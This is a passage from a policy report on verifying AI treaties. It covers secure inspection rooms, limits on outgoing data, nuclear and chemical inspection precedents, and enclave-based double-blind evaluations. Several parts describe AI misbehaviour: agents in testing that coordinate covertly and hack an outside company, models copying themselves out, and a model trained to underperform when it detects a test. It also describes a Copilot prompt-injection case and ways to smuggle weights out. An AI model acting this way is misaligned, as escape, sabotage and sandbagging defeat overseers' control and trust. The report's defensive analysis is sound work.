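If relations with the host break down, inspectors may lose their evidence as well as their access, while the developer keeps its weights. From February 2021 Iran withheld recordings made by IAEA cameras at some of its nuclear sites, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The agency still has a gap in its records. An AI inspectorate could limit the damage by sending cryptographic fingerprints of its logs abroad every day. Inspectors could later use these to detect altered logs, but not to recover logs that the host had destroyed.

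Inspectors do not always need to enter the most secret rooms. At Votkinsk, the Americans who lived beside the Soviet missile factory had no right to go inside. They watched the fence and the gates, and could examine only vehicles and containers big enough to hold a banned missile. This let them check large objects without exposing most of the factory's secrets. But it depended on Soviet cooperation. In March 1990, during a dispute over the American x-ray equipment, the Soviets shipped several missiles out of the factory without letting the inspectors scan them, and the Americans could only protest.

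Inspectors stationed permanently at a data centre could watch its cables and doors in the same way. This would remove the problem of advance notice, since they would already be there. The size rule would work well on the cables, because a stolen model contains far more data than a test report, but badly at the doors, because a drive holding the model fits in a pocket.

### The agency's own laboratory

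If an agency examines weights in its own laboratory, it controls the machines, so the developer cannot make them play back prepared answers. The developer could still send the wrong model, so inspectors would have to check its fingerprint. But the agency's staff would then be in the best position to fake a result, perhaps on behalf of a government.

Nuclear and chemical inspectorates guard against this by splitting samples among laboratories. The IAEA has laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and also uses others in its member states. Inspectors wipe surfaces in a plant with several cotton cloths, and the agency can send cloths from the same spot to different laboratories under code numbers. Analysts then do not know which country they are checking, and if one invented a result, the other laboratories' results could contradict it. The OPCW, which has its own laboratory near The Hague,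 similarly sends samples to at least two designated laboratories.

If several laboratories examined a model, each would need a full copy. If each of three laboratories had a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one loss would be about 3%. It would be better to examine the weights at one site, where two teams could write their own tests without consulting each other, run them on the same machine, and each keep a copy of the results.

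Many parties could steal weights from an agency's laboratory, including its staff, the host state, the companies that maintain its machines and any intelligence service that gets an agent inside. A state that left the treaty could not be sure of getting every copy back. The agency could store the weights encrypted and give the developer part of the key, but it would have to decrypt them to run a test, and someone could copy them then. The United States, which does not let chemical samples from its sites leave the country, would probably not agree to send weights abroad.

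An agency's laboratory would suit open-weight models, whose weights are already public and so don't need protection from theft. Inspectors could also use it to develop their tests and check their equipment before a visit.

### A jointly controlled facility

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose using two data centres whose hardware both sides have checked. One is on the developer's territory and the other is in a neutral country. The process has four steps:

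1. While the developer trains or runs its model, equipment in the first data centre records fingerprints of the data. Both sides get the fingerprints, but not the data.
2. The developer sends the data, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
3. The neutral data centre checks the data against the fingerprints and runs the inspectors' tests. The inspectors do not see the model, the developer does not see the tests, and both get the results.
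4. The neutral data centre deletes the data in a way that both sides can verify.

This would make it hard to substitute another model, because the substitute's fingerprints would not match. Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that fully does this, but they think existing hardware could come close. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful and call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". They add that physical access can often make up for missing technology, which is a good reason to let inspectors watch the machines in person.

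The fourth step is also less certain than it sounds, because deletion is hard to prove. The two sides could come close to proving it by controlling everything that leaves the building, cutting the power to clear the chips' memory, and jointly shredding the drives. They could afford to destroy the drives, because a terabyte of storage costs very little compared with the model on it.

At a joint facility, the most likely thief is whichever side managed to hide something in the hardware. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that engineers from both sides examine the hardware together. If the sides took turns instead, the last one to handle a machine could tamper with it.

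AI chips fail fairly often, and an inspector would have to attend each replacement. The eleven servers needed to fine-tune a model with a trillion parameters contain 88 chips. If 9% of chips failed each year, an inspector would have to supervise about eight repairs a year. That is manageable for one room, but supervising repairs would be a serious burden in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

Joint control is most fragile when the building stands on one side's land. North and South Korea opened a joint liaison office at Kaesong, in the North, in 2018, and North Korea blew it up two years later. A neutral host would be safer, though it could seize the machines itself. Harack and colleagues suggest several neutral sites in different jurisdictions, which would allow independent checks on important results but also give thieves more targets.

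The machines could erase their keys if either side withdrew. But either side could then withdraw to stop a test that was going badly for it, so the treaty should treat an unexplained erasure as a refusal of inspection.

Joint control probably matters more than neutral ground. A jointly controlled room in or near the developer's data centre, which neither side could enter alone, would provide much of the benefit. The weights would travel only a short distance and stay within the owner's jurisdiction, and inspectors would no longer have to trust the developer's machines. The main drawback is that the inspected state could still storm the room, but it already has the weights and would gain only the inspectors' tests and records. A neutral site could be reserved for disputes that inspections in the first room had failed to settle.

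### Building the room

The most detailed public design comes from Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft by a nonprofit task force that includes engineers from AI companies. They adapt American rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence:

- **Walls:** The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with sound insulation and, if safety codes allow, no windows. Shielding blocks radio signals, and filters on the power supply stop anyone from learning about the computations by measuring the current.
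- **Doors:** People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else.
- **Devices:** Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden, and all equipment uses cables.
- **People:** Two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort, and the site logs everything they do.

An ordinary data centre would probably need a new room to meet these rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals, except at classified sites.

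Thiergart and colleagues designed the room for a company guarding its own secrets, so some of their rules would need changing for inspections. The two-person rule should require one person from each side, because two employees of the developer could cheat together. The ban on cameras makes sense while people are working, but inspectors would want to know if anyone entered between visits. A camera outside the room could film the sealed door without capturing any screens.

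The ban on writing code inside is harder to adapt. Thiergart and colleagues allow only tested and digitally signed programs in the part of the network that holds weights, so an inspector who noticed something odd could not write a new test on the spot. If the developer reviewed every test in advance, it could also train the model to pass. As a compromise, both sides could approve a general testing program before the visit, while the inspectors keep the questions secret. Inspectors could then change the questions freely, but a new kind of test would need another review.

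Seals would make it harder to tamper with the machines secretly between visits, though they would not stop anyone from opening one. The IAEA uses seals with unique marks, which it can compare with earlier records to see if someone has replaced a seal. Each side should attach its own seal, since a government could probably forge one that it had made itself.

**Logs** need similar treatment. Both sides should receive a copy of each log as the machine writes it, and each entry should include a fingerprint of the one before, so that an altered entry would no longer match the fingerprint in the next. Hurel and colleagues also recommend reviewing the logs of each session and having evaluators' accounts expire automatically. If an account still worked after the inspectors left, someone who stole its password could use it.

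### How secure are AI companies now?

The usual scale for AI security comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, who published *Securing AI Model Weights* for the research organisation RAND in 2024. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive was a co-author. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives short definitions of RAND's five security levels:

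| Level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level hackers |
| SL5 | Most of those hackers' top-priority operations |

A model restricted by treaty would be a top-priority target for several governments, so an inspection site should aim for SL5. For that level, Thiergart and colleagues imagine an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

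Companies are well short of this. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to an outside contractor. Reaching a model is much less serious than taking its weights, but the incident shows how an outsider's access can spread to other people.

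Some of the necessary protections are already in use. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it limited outgoing data and required two people to authorise certain actions, though it designed these measures to stop thieves not working for a state. The SL5 task force wants companies to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that developers could build SL5 data centres today with proven technology if they used them only to run finished models. Such a site would have few connections, fixed software and strict limits on entry. These restrictions would make it unattractive to most businesses but fairly suitable for inspections. RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so the claim remains untested. The design would also need changes to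 allow fine-tuning, which alters a finished model.

Standards are still being drafted. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) and invited comments until 25 September. The draft analyses threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). A NIST workshop agenda (2026) includes July talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a framework from CAISI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still lists tamper-proof hardware for weights and methods of auditing AI companies among the field's unfinished tasks.

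None of this is an international standard, and in May 2026 Hurel and colleagues found no shared standard for outside access to frontier models. The American drafts would be a sensible starting point, but parts of the underlying rules on signal leakage are secret. China could not check that a room met those rules, so the treaty would need its own published limits on leakage and a joint test.

If a government can already hack a company at SL3, it has less need to plant a spy in an inspection team, so a developer at that level can hardly claim that inspectors are its greatest danger. As companies approach SL5, however, inspectors could become the easiest way to get at the weights, and the rules for them would have to get stricter.

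### How long would it take to send out a model?

A limit on outgoing data protects weights even if nobody notices the thief, because it slows the transfer. The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so sending it at one gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds.

| Speed of connection | One terabyte | The same model compressed to a quarter |
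|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 6 years |

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data, because an attacker who took over the software could switch off a limit set there. The method works only if the model is much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave. An inspection meets this condition because the inspectors need scores and a report. The weights can still enter quickly through a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. RAND's design also uses data diodes.

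Compression makes theft faster, but not fast enough to be practical over a slow link. The last column shows the times for a model compressed from eight bits per weight to two, which makes it somewhat less accurate. Theft would still take six years, far longer than an inspection, and most models would be obsolete by then.

**Partial theft** is a bigger weakness. A random tenth of a model's weights is nearly useless alone, but a thief could collect the rest over several visits. Some thefts also need much less data. If a developer had fine-tuned a public open-weight model by adding 200 megabytes of new weights, a thief could download the public part and would have to steal only the addition, which would take about 44 hours at 10 kilobits per second.

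The model's answers also have value, because a competitor could train on them. In 30 days, a 10-kilobit-per-second link can carry about 3.2 gigabytes, or roughly 6,000 books' worth of text. The site should therefore limit the total amount of data that leaves as well as the speed. With a cap of 10 megabytes per visit, stealing the whole terabyte would take 100,000 visits, and stealing the 200-megabyte addition would take 20. The cap would still allow more than a million words of results.

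A total cap also helps against hidden messages. Harack and colleagues warn that someone could hide data in digits that look like random noise, such as the last digits of the times in a log. Inspectors might never spot this, but the hidden data would still count towards the cap.

**Carried drives** bypass all these limits. A memory card smaller than a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and carrying it out in ten minutes would move data at about 13 gigabits per second. But the thief would first need a working port and, at 100 megabytes per second, nearly three hours to fill the card. Locking the machines in a sealed cabinet, with only a screen and keyboard outside, would be more reliable than trying to find the card later.

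Limits on data do not affect what people remember. A separate RAND report finds that insights about how to build models are so widely distributed that they are harder to protect than weights.

### Searching inspectors at the exit

Guards at a secret site would normally search everyone who leaves, but they would need consent to search an inspector with a diplomat's inviolability. Treaty drafters have three main ways to deal with this.

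**Consent to search** is the simplest option. Diplomats already accept something similar at airports, where an airline may refuse to carry a passenger who declines the security check. An AI treaty could make a scan a condition of entering the room. The inspectorate should give this consent in the treaty, because the immunity exists for the inspectorate's benefit and an individual inspector might not have the power to waive it.

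The rule needs to apply mainly on the way in. An inspector who refuses a scan at the entrance stays outside, but a refusal at the exit creates a crisis because the guards may not detain the inspector. A treaty could allow a short delay while the head of the inspectorate decides what to do, but a guard who abused that power could keep honest inspectors from reporting a breach.

The search should not involve reading anything. Security teams look for hidden microphones with detectors that can find even switched-off electronics, and the same equipment could find a memory card without revealing an inspector's notes. It might miss a very small card, especially one inside the body, and few inspectors would agree to a more intimate search.

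**Keeping the inspectors' computers in the room** removes most of the need for searches. Both sides would destroy the storage after each visit. The IAEA already leaves cameras at nuclear plants between inspections. However, a developer left alone with a computer for months could study the tests on it or change how it worked. Joint seals would reduce this risk, and inspectors could wipe their tests before leaving.

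**Agency devices under joint seal** would let inspectors take evidence back to headquarters. Both sides would seal a device at the site, and the agency would open it there with a representative of the inspected state present. An intact seal would show that nobody added or removed anything on the journey, but not what was on the device when they sealed it, so a stolen model could leave the country on a sealed drive.

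Limiting the device's memory would solve that problem better than the seal does. If the device held only 10 megabytes, inspectors could encrypt everything on it, and the state would risk losing at most one hundred-thousandth of a one-terabyte model.

Equipment that stays in the room looks like the best basis for security, with one small sealed device for the results and scans as a backstop. Inspectors could also change into pocketless overalls at the entrance, which is a little undignified but much less intrusive than a body search. These rules would have to state that they override the general immunities. Otherwise, an inspector could agree to them on arrival and then invoke inviolability at the exit.

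### Keeping the model inside

The site must also prevent the model from acting on systems outside it. Many frontier models now work as agents, which can write programs, use websites and pursue a task for hours without supervision. In the incident that METR investigated, OpenAI agents that were being tested coordinated through an unauthorised message board and spent several days hacking the company Hugging Face. An inspectorate that let something similar happen could harm people outside and would probably lose its access everywhere.

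Inspections could be riskier than ordinary tests because inspectors may want to remove a model's trained refusals. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a model might try to copy itself out or sabotage research, and they treat such a model as a kind of insider. They expect most defences against foreign spies to help with this threat too, but their first draft has no measures specific to it.

The limits on outgoing data would help most, because a link of 10 kilobits per second would slow a terabyte model copying itself out as much as it would slow a thief. But a harmful command may be only a few bytes long, so the link must not connect to the internet. Results should leave as files that a person has checked, over a connection that cannot carry commands to other machines.

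Cutting off the internet makes some tests less realistic. An agent that normally searches the web may do worse without it, so inspectors could underestimate what the model can do. Inspectors could give the model copies of websites and imitation company networks inside the room. These take time to build and will never include everything, but letting the model use the real internet would create a route out for both the model and its weights. Harack and colleagues also note that their scheme could not verify computations that rely on the internet.

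The model's answers need careful handling after they leave the site. Hurel and colleagues describe a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, which let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant leak private data. A tested model's answers could contain similar instructions. If officials at headquarters asked an AI assistant to summarise the answers, it might follow those instructions. Any assistant that reads raw answers should therefore have no access to other files or to the network.

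Either side should be able to stop a test at once with a switch that cuts the power and does not depend on software. A developer might use it to prevent an embarrassing result, so the two sides should record each stop in the shared log and resume the test after a joint check. When testing ends, they should destroy any copy of the model that inspectors have fine-tuned to remove its refusals, because it would be more dangerous in a criminal's hands than the developer's original.

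## How have arms inspectors checked secret objects without seeing them?

Arms inspectors have negotiated what they may look at, on condition that the owner answers their question in some other way. They have also used machines that measure a secret object but show only an agreed result. Chemical weapons inspectors can use both methods in working factories. For nuclear warheads, governments have tried such machines only in demonstrations and exercises. Much of this would help protect model weights, but inspectors testing a model would need to answer many questions rather than the one fixed question that a warhead test is designed to answer.

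### The trade-off between transparency and security

In the test-ban talks of 1963, any visit that could prove compliance could also be used for spying. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Inspectors who check nuclear weapons at a military base, for example, may also learn where the base is vulnerable. The tradeoff can prevent verification altogether. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to collect information about the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets.

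According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond whether the state is complying, and how much the other side already knows from spying. Better equipment can change only how much a check reveals. If a check revealed nothing beyond compliance, there might be no trade-off.

The same fact can also be harmless at one site and secret at another. Inspectors might want to confirm that every AI chip is where its owner declared it. A company may not mind revealing where its chips are, but armed forces that depend on their chips would be giving a rival a list of targets.

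### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules on managed access. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the inspected state must let the team into the site but negotiates how much it sees. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the state may:

- remove papers from offices
- cover equipment, including computers
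- log off computers and switch off instrument displays
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present
- let inspectors choose a set number of buildings or rooms at random
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

In return, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The state may not hide anything in order to conceal a violation. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive method that could work, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

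Lifting part of a cover helps chemical inspectors identify what is underneath because a reactor looks different from a filing cabinet. A server looks the same whether it is training a banned model or calculating wages, so a developer that covered its screens would have to offer measurements instead, such as records of power use or fingerprints of files. The rules on leaving the site also suit chemicals better than model weights. Inspectors may examine vehicles on their way out, but not people or their private cars, so they could easily miss a storage drive.

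Random selection would work for large training runs but not for finished models. Suppose a banned run occupies 5% of the servers in a very large data centre. If inspectors could tell what each server was doing, checking 60 at random would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one involved in the run. A finished model can be stored on a single drive among thousands, so a random check would probably miss it.

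The IAEA's rules for managed access are in its Additional Protocol. Member states adopted the model text in 1997, after yearly inspections had almost entirely missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, according to Kerr and Nikitin (2017) of the Congressional Research Service. Article 7 lets a state request managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety and security requirements, or stop the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons. But the arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from obtaining "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

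The IAEA's wording would be better for an AI treaty than the chemical convention's. Under the convention, a state can make every reasonable effort and still leave the question unanswered, whereas the IAEA's rule requires arrangements that allow an answer.

Inspectors can also let the host do the work while they watch. In 2015 the IAEA wanted samples from Parchin, an Iranian military site where it suspected past weapons research. Under a separate arrangement, Iranian staff took the samples without inspectors in the room, and the agency monitored them remotely. It found two particles of processed uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. Critics objected that Iran was the suspect and had collected the evidence itself. Inspectors who let a developer's staff type all the commands would face the same objection, and they would be less likely to notice a trick because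 most of what a computer does is invisible.

### Did chemical inspections expose trade secrets?

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, reports that before the convention took effect, the American chemical industry's main concern about inspections was losing trade secrets to industrial espionage. Inspection teams would include people from rival countries, who might be tempted to collect more information than they needed. The study concludes that companies could manage the threat with careful preparation, for example by covering equipment and rehearsing with mock inspections. It adds that inspections might increase the danger only slightly, because spies already had many other ways to obtain secrets.

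Experience since then mostly supports that conclusion. The UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) tells companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use would arouse suspicion and prompt more questions. Britain receives about ten inspections a year, and most end without incident. Before the team leaves, British officials check that the inspectors' hard drives are blank and that the team is not taking documents without the company's consent. The company can also ask for changes to a draft report that contains business secrets. OPCW inspectors accept these checks even though their papers are legally inviolable, which is encouraging for AI.

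Caution is needed because a company may never find out that an inspector has passed on a secret. Also, according to the British guide, no state has yet requested a challenge inspection, which is the hardest case. Governments have practised them only in exercises, where nobody had a weapons programme to hide.

The conclusion is also less reassuring for model weights, because someone who copies a weights file has the finished product, while a few valves and temperatures reveal only part of a chemical process.

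### Chemical analysers that hide most of their results

The OPCW's main instrument combines a gas chromatograph and a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph sends a vaporised sample through a long, thin tube, and different chemicals come out at different times. The spectrometer then breaks each chemical into charged fragments and records their masses. Software compares the fragment pattern and the timing with the OPCW's database, which had mass data for 4,022 chemicals in 2016.

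This could expose a company's recipe, so the instrument has two modes. In open mode, inspectors see the full results and can search commercial libraries that cover many ordinary chemicals. In restricted mode, which the OPCW also calls "blinded", the software reports only matches with the OPCW database.

Most countries chose the open mode. The OPCW's *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-Up Period* (2008) covers the first 13 inspections with sampling, in 13 countries, and only two used the restricted mode. The inspected plants handled chemicals that have limited commercial uses and could serve as weapons or their ingredients. Some governments had objected that the commercial libraries were already on the instrument's computer, so the OPCW removed them and now installs them only with the host's permission. This is a better safeguard than a software setting, which inspectors could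 secretly change.

The restricted mode can harm an innocent company. An ordinary chemical sometimes resembles a banned one closely enough to cause a false match, and inspectors who cannot see the full results may be unable to identify it. By October 2008, 10 of 18 sampling inspections had produced false matches, according to the OPCW's answers in a leaked American cable, Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008). Inspectors resolved eight cases by examining the data more closely, but for the other two they needed a commercial library, which the host allowed them to use.

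At first, switching out of restricted mode required reinstalling the computer's hard drive and analysing the sample again. The OPCW's *New Features in Sampling and Analysis During Schedule 2 Inspections* (2009) announced a more flexible version that let inspectors consult a commercial library, if the host agreed, while the other protections stayed on.

The restricted mode can also miss chemicals, because it reports only those in its database. At one of the first 13 inspections, the database had no data on three of the four relevant chemicals that the plant had openly declared. The instrument would not have identified those three in a hidden batch.

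The cable also records a dispute about when inspectors may take samples. The United States wanted a reason specific to each site, and wanted inspectors to consider less intrusive methods first. The OPCW answered that the convention's wording, that sampling "shall be undertaken" at these plants, was reason enough. It kept sampling, though only at eight or nine of the 42 such plants it inspected each year. The OPCW's *Progress Report on the Use of Sampling and Analysis* (2016) counts 82 inspections with sampling by February 2016. False matches were still routine, but the teams had resolved them.

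Updating the instruments has been harder. In *Verification* (2015), the OPCW's scientific advisers attributed the delays more to member states' reluctance to accept and pay for new methods and reference data than to scientific difficulties. In July 2025 the OPCW still needed the inspected state's agreement to use data on chemicals outside the convention's lists.

### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

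Gamma rays and neutrons from a warhead can show that it contains plutonium, but detailed measurements also reveal its design. The non-proliferation treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members from helping other countries to build weapons, so they cannot show these measurements to international inspectors. An information barrier solves this by keeping the measurements inside a sealed system and displaying only the answer to an agreed question.

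The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to be able to confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons stayed out of new ones, even while it was still in its secret shape. The equipment would check a closed container for three properties:

- It contained plutonium.
- The plutonium was weapons-grade, with no more than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239.
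- There was more of it than an agreed minimum.

Gamma rays reveal the type of plutonium, and counting neutrons helps measure its mass. Inspectors would see only pass or fail lights. The three parties also drafted a model legal agreement, but neither country signed one. A Russian weapons laboratory later finished a prototype and demonstrated it to American specialists in 2009. In open mode it showed the full data for unclassified plutonium, and in secure mode it showed only the lights.

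Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. In their 2009 exercise they swapped roles, so Norway played the country with nuclear weapons and Britain sent the inspectors. This kept real warhead secrets out of the exercise, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. Their information barrier showed a green light if it detected the agreed material and a red one if it did not.

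Both projects had to assure the owner of the secret that the equipment leaked nothing, which is called certification, and assure the inspectors that the result was genuine, which is called authentication. An owner would worry that a device brought by the inspectors contained a hidden memory or transmitter, while inspectors would worry that the owner's device had a hidden switch that turned the light green.

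Protecting the owner's secrets conflicts with letting inspectors check the measuring device. Once the device has measured a real warhead, it may contain secret data, so the owner won't let inspectors take it away and open it. But if inspectors can examine it only before the measurement, the owner has time to alter it before it is used.

The British and Norwegian teams therefore designed their device together and kept it simple. Inspectors can also select devices at random. Suppose the owner supplies ten copies, and inspectors pick one to use and another to dismantle. If dismantling always exposes a rigged device, the owner's best strategy is to rig five, which gives a 28% chance that inspectors use a rigged device without discovering the cheating. If inspectors dismantle three copies, the owner's best chance falls to 13%. However, dismantling may miss a change hidden inside a chip.

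### A test that never records the secret

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid storing the secret measurement in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). Cryptographers invented zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The warhead version shows that two objects are the same without revealing what either looks like.

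The inspector first needs one warhead that is almost certainly real, perhaps chosen at random from a deployed missile. The owner must then prove that another warhead matches it. A machine fires neutrons at each object, and detectors count the ones that pass through. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the raw counts would form a picture of the inside, much like an x-ray.

To hide that picture, the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count before the test. The owner chooses these counts so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. This invented example has three detectors and a target of 1,000:

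| Detector | Secret starting count | Real warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| B | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 650 | 1,150 |
| C | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. For a real warhead they are all about 1,000, so they reveal nothing about its shape. The inspector can identify the fake because the total at detector B is 150 too high. Neutron counts vary randomly by roughly the square root of their average, or about 32 for an average of 1,000, so chance would hardly ever produce an extra 150.

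The random variation could reveal the secret. If detector A always started at exactly 700, only the 300 neutrons from the warhead would vary, by about 17. An inspector who repeated the test many times could measure that variation and calculate the 300 from it. The owner therefore lets the starting count vary too, around an average of 700. The total then varies by about 32, regardless of how much of the 1,000 comes from the warhead.

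An owner could also try to cheat by starting detector B at 350, so that the fake brought it to 1,000. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on the known warhead. If the owner has adjusted one set to suit the fake, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will use it on the real warhead, and both objects will then give the wrong totals. After five rounds with new detectors, a cheating owner would have a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected.

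The proposed detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they need no electronics that someone could rig. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston showed that the method could tell apart different arrangements of metal cubes. The method remains a laboratory demonstration. The test is worthless if the first warhead is a fake, and a failed test reveals something about the object, even if the cause was an innocent difference in manufacturing.

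### What carries over to model weights

Inspectors can compare two secret sets of model weights more easily than two warheads, because they can use file fingerprints instead of neutrons and secret starting counts. They still need a reference they trust, which could come from a server that is answering customers, just as a reference warhead could come from a deployed missile. A match shows only that the two models are the same, not what either can do.

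**Limiting the answers** inspectors receive also protects model weights well. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, however large the model is. A dishonest inspector could disguise questions about the weights as tests, but at one answer per second it would take about 250,000 years to read out a one-terabyte model. Smaller secrets are less safe, since seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find out how many layers a model has if the number is between 1 and 128.

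Trust in the equipment is just as hard to establish. A secure enclave is the computing counterpart of an information barrier, and here too the developer must certify the equipment and the inspectors must authenticate it. An AI chip is far more complicated than a box with two lights, so taking a few copies apart would give less assurance.

The biggest difference is the question inspectors must answer. The Trilateral Initiative needed to establish three physical properties, which will be the same in fifty years. Inspectors of a model might ask whether it can design a pathogen, break into a power company or help to build a better model, and each question needs many tests. New models would make some of those tests obsolete within a year or two. If every member state had to approve each new test, as they might have to for a new chemical inspection rule, the list of tests would always be out of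 date.

Owners of warheads and owners of banned models also have opposite incentives. In a warhead test, the owner wants to pass off a fake as the real thing, which is difficult because lead does not emit plutonium's gamma rays. The owner of a banned model wants it to look weaker than it is, and could train it to give bad answers whenever it detects a test. The inspectors would then see a green light for a banned model, even though the test had measured its answers correctly.

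This is an example of what Harack and colleagues describe as an uneven burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an ability by demonstrating it, but it needs much more evidence to prove that it lacks one. Accounting for all of a country's AI chips would help, because the more computing power inspectors can explain, the less remains for secret work. It would help least with finished models, which need far fewer chips to run than to train.

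An AI treaty could handle the test machine and the test questions separately. Both sides would take as long as they needed to certify and authenticate the machine, while a standing panel of experts added new tests every few months without reopening the treaty. The machine should start in a restricted mode that reports only scores. If a model failed, the developer could choose to show inspectors its answers, as chemical plants have done to clear up false matches. If a model passed but other evidence suggested that it had a hidden ability, the developer would have no reason to volunteer more information, so inspectors would need a separate right to request it.

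## Can secure enclaves let inspectors test a model without holding its weights?

Secure enclaves can let inspectors run at least simple tests on small models without holding the weights, provided both sides trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever can physically reach the machine. In 2026 two outside organisations questioned a Google model inside a secure enclave without seeing its weights or revealing their questions to Google. Rival governments would have much less reason to trust such a machine, and the results of tests that examine a model's internals could leak its weights.

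### How a test inside an enclave works

Like an information barrier for warheads, an enclave takes in secrets and lets out only an agreed result. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can share one:

1. **Keys in the chip:** The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor. From these the chip derives a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
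2. **Encrypted memory:** Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in main memory. The people who run the computer could normally read that memory, but now they see only scrambled data.
3. **Measurement:** As the machine starts up, each layer of software computes a fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control. The chain runs from the firmware through the operating system to the program that will run the test.
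4. **Reproducible builds:** A fingerprint identifies a program without showing what it does. The programmers therefore publish the source code and a way of building it that always produces exactly the same file. Anyone can repeat the build and compare fingerprints.
5. **Attestation:** The chip signs a report listing the fingerprints. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. Each also sends a random number for the chip to include, which proves that the report is new.
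6. **Release of the secrets:** Only now does the developer send the weights and the evaluator send the questions, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
7. **Release of the result:** Once both sides have approved the program, it runs and sends the agreed result to whoever is entitled to it. The enclave then shuts down.

Large models run on AI chips, so the protection has to cover these chips as well as the main processor. Recent NVIDIA chips can produce their own attestation and encrypt the data they exchange with the processor.

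The fingerprints describe the software as it starts, so the software must be impossible to change afterwards. Trask, Messing and colleagues give the example of an administrator who logs in remotely after the attestation and rewrites the program. An enclave's operating system therefore disables remote login, keyboard and screen. The example also casts doubt on their hope that a future enclave would halt if a model inside it tampered with its own weights or restrictions. The machine would have to keep measuring its software during the test to detect the change.

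Both sides may also have code to hide, such as the developer's method of running the model or the evaluator's method of grading it. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two arrays of numbers, but not sending data over a network.

### The double-blind evaluation of 2026

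Evaluators normally send their questions to the developer's own servers, where the developer could read them and train the next model to answer them well. The 2025 position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

Google announced a test of the alternative on 27 August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google DeepMind's smaller commercial models, on a machine in Google's own cloud. The machine had an Intel processor with an enclave and one NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

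Two evaluators took part, one after the other, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software for submitting and approving code. The first was AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, which used reserve questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

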